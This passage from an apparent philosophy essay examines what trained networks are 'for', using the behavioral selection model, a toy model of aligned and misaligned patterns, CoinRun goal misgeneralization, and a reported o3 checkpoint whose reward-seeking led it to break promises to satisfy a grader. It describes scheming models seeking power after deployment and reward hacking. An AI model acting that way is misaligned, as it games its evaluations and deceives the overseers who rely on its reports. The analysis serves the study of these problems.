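Reward-seeking is only one of the motives that could produce good scores. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, treat a network's decisions as the work of many "cognitive patterns", meaning computations inside the network that influence what it does. A pattern gains influence in training to the extent that the behaviour it produces leads training to strengthen it. They imagine a coding model whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a second network. Three very different kinds of motive could earn the maximum:

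| Motive | Why it scores well in training | What to expect afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking, or seeking something close to reward | The model aims at the score | It probably goes on following whatever gets rewarded |
| Scheming | The model has some long-term goal and needs good scores to reach deployment | It tries to gain power, which helps with almost any long-term goal |
| A mixture of narrower motives | A different habit suits each kind of task | It depends on the habits |

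Doing what the developers intend may score lower than any of these. For example, if some of the tests are wrong, a model that writes correct code will fail them. But training does not fully maximise the score, so the intended motive could still prevail. According to Mallen and Shlegeris, the outcome depends partly on which patterns are likely from the start. Pretraining may favour some, simple motives may be easier to learn, and scheming requires extra reasoning that training may discourage.

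Geodesic, a research group, published a small mathematical model of this in July 2026. It contains an ineffective pattern, which usually fails the task, and an aligned and a misaligned pattern, which do equally well in training but behave differently outside it. Each update changes the strength of a pattern by an amount proportional to

(share of attempts that use the pattern) × (its average reward − the overall average reward)

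Suppose that 80% of attempts use the ineffective pattern and earn 0, 15% use the aligned pattern and earn 1, and 5% use the misaligned pattern and also earn 1. The average is 0.2, so the aligned and misaligned patterns both beat it by 0.8. The aligned pattern's strength changes by 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12 and the misaligned pattern's by 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. The aligned pattern pulls further ahead because it started out three times as common, although it earned no more per attempt. If the starting shares were reversed, the misaligned pattern would pull ahead in the same way, and the scores during training would be identical.

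Geodesic stresses that the model does not prove that language models behave like this, but the model does expose a limit of selected functions. Training favours both successful patterns over the ineffective one, but neither over the other. On the selected-effects account, both patterns have the function of completing the task, although one of them will do something quite different after training. A complete and correct statement of what training selected for would therefore not tell developers how the network will behave after training, which is what they most want to know.

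The follow-up post *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes the same point about motives, that those producing very similar behaviour in training can lead to very different results in deployment. It also concedes that the model leaves out how an AI system's motives might change as it reflects on them, which could matter more than selection.

### Two networks with identical weights

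In the next case, which is hypothetical, two developers train CoinRun agents on the same levels, with the coin always beside the end wall. They start from the same random weights and use the same random numbers throughout. One developer's program awards 10 points for touching the coin, while the other's awards 10 points for reaching the place beside the wall and treats the coin as decoration. In every level the programs award the same points at the same moment, so every update is the same and the networks end up with identical weights.

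Unlike the Swampman case and the lucky models that Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine, this case involves no lucky accident. The two networks respond identically to every input, and further training on the same data and rewards would change them in the same way. If somebody moves the coin, both run past it. But on the reading that follows Millikan, the first network's tendency to go right has the function of reaching coins and has failed, while the second's has the function of reaching the end of the level and has succeeded.

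Some selected-effects accounts do not distinguish the two networks. Goldstein and Levinstein base the function of a weight configuration on its role in reducing the loss, and that role was the same in both networks. One could add that the weights responded only to points, which were also the same. Someone who thinks the functions differ can answer that touching the coin caused the points in only one of the histories. This is true, but that difference would have affected the weights only in levels that neither network played. Examining or testing the networks could not reveal it, so one would have to look at the developers' programs.

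The main accounts give these verdicts on the three cases:

| | The agent runs past the coin | The late checkpoint breaks its promise | The networks have identical weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected effects | Going right is for reaching coins and has failed (following Millikan), or is just for going right and has succeeded (following Neander) | If reward-seeking spread by earning high scores, it is doing what it is for | The functions can differ |
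| Causal role | The parts that steer the agent contribute to its capacity to reach the end of the level | Any parts that track the grader contribute to the capacity to earn high scores | The functions are the same for any given capacity |
| Deployment function | The system has failed if people use it to collect coins | The system has failed if people use it for honest work | The functions are the same if people use both networks for the same thing |

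The table leaves out accounts that tie functions to survival or self-maintenance, because none of these networks keeps itself in existence the way an organism does.

### Whether the four conditions hold

There is a good case that trained networks can meet the four conditions for keeping two concepts of function: the concepts answer different questions, speakers make clear which one they mean, each concept has its own evidence, and no practical decision forces a choice between them.

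Why a circuit formed is a different question from what it does now. The CoinRun agent acquired its tendency to go right because going right led to coins, but that tendency now takes it past them. The networks with identical weights show the difference especially clearly, because they now work in the same way and differ only in how they came about.

A developer who says "This model is for giving honest answers" might mean that training rewarded honest answers, that the model gives them, or that a company uses it to give them. The developer can say which one they meant if somebody asks.

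The condition about evidence is easy to break, but people can meet it. Inferring from the reward in CoinRun that the agent would look for coins would be the same kind of mistake as inferring from biochemical activity that most of the genome is there because of what it does. Brown and Young obtained the separate evidence. They could not have inferred from the reward that agents learn shapes faster than colours, so they estimated this from how trained agents behaved.

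Practical decisions pose a problem for pluralism. Suppose a model kept its promises throughout training, and a company must decide whether to let it work where nobody will check the results. The company needs a single answer about what the model will pursue there. If the model's honesty depended on its beliefs about the grader, letting it work unchecked could be a mistake even if its training history and past behaviour both looked excellent.

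A pluralist can reply that the purpose of the decision determines which concept to use, just as the purpose of a conservation rule determines whether a dormant species counts. A decision about safety concerns what the model will do, so the company should go by the model's present dispositions rather than what training selected for. This works for CoinRun once somebody has moved the coin and watched what the agent does, but it helps less before then, because nobody has yet observed the disposition that matters. A causal-role analysis does not automatically fill this gap, because it explains a capacity that researchers have chosen to study, and they may not know that a model can break promises to satisfy a grader until they see it happen.

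Prediction also seems to be a third question, which neither concept of function was meant to answer. This protects pluralism as a view about explanation, but it makes the fourth condition harder to meet for networks than for hearts. A heart usually does in the next patient what hearts have done before, so it rarely matters which concept a cardiologist has in mind. But developers regularly put networks into new conditions, and when they ask what a network is for, they often want to know what it will do there.

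### History as evidence and as a standard

Defenders of etiological functions can answer that training history is still useful because it is evidence about what the model will pursue and supplies a standard that the model can fail to meet.

The claim about evidence is correct. Brown and Young's method predicted correctly about 10 percentage points more often when it took earlier training into account. Højmark and colleagues needed checkpoints from different points in the run to show that reward-seeking had increased. But history can be evidence of a disposition without determining what anything is for. Doctors ask about a patient's family history because it helps them predict heart disease, which does not commit them to any account of the heart's function. As the two identical networks show, history would become redundant if somebody could work out from the weights alone how a network would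 respond to any input. Nobody can do that for a large model, and until somebody can, history will remain important evidence.

Training history is also limited evidence. In Geodesic's model, the scores during training are the same whichever pattern prevails, so one would also have to know which patterns were common at the start. A company could learn something about that by testing its model before reinforcement learning begins, but different motives can produce the same answers in those tests too.

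*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* follows Shea in counting an outcome as successful if outcomes of that kind helped to create or strengthen the disposition that produced it. By this standard, the CoinRun agent fails when it runs past a coin. That is an advantage over a causal-role analysis alone, which can describe where the agent goes but not what it got wrong.

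By the same historical standard, if high scores strengthened the late o3 checkpoint's reward-seeking, a broken promise that earns a high score counts as a success. The developers would still call it a failure, because they wanted the model to keep its promises. History gives the right standard only when training rewards what the developers want, as it did in CoinRun. In the constructed case, the historical standard would count one network as failing and the other as succeeding, although a customer who had bought both to collect coins would have the same complaint about each.
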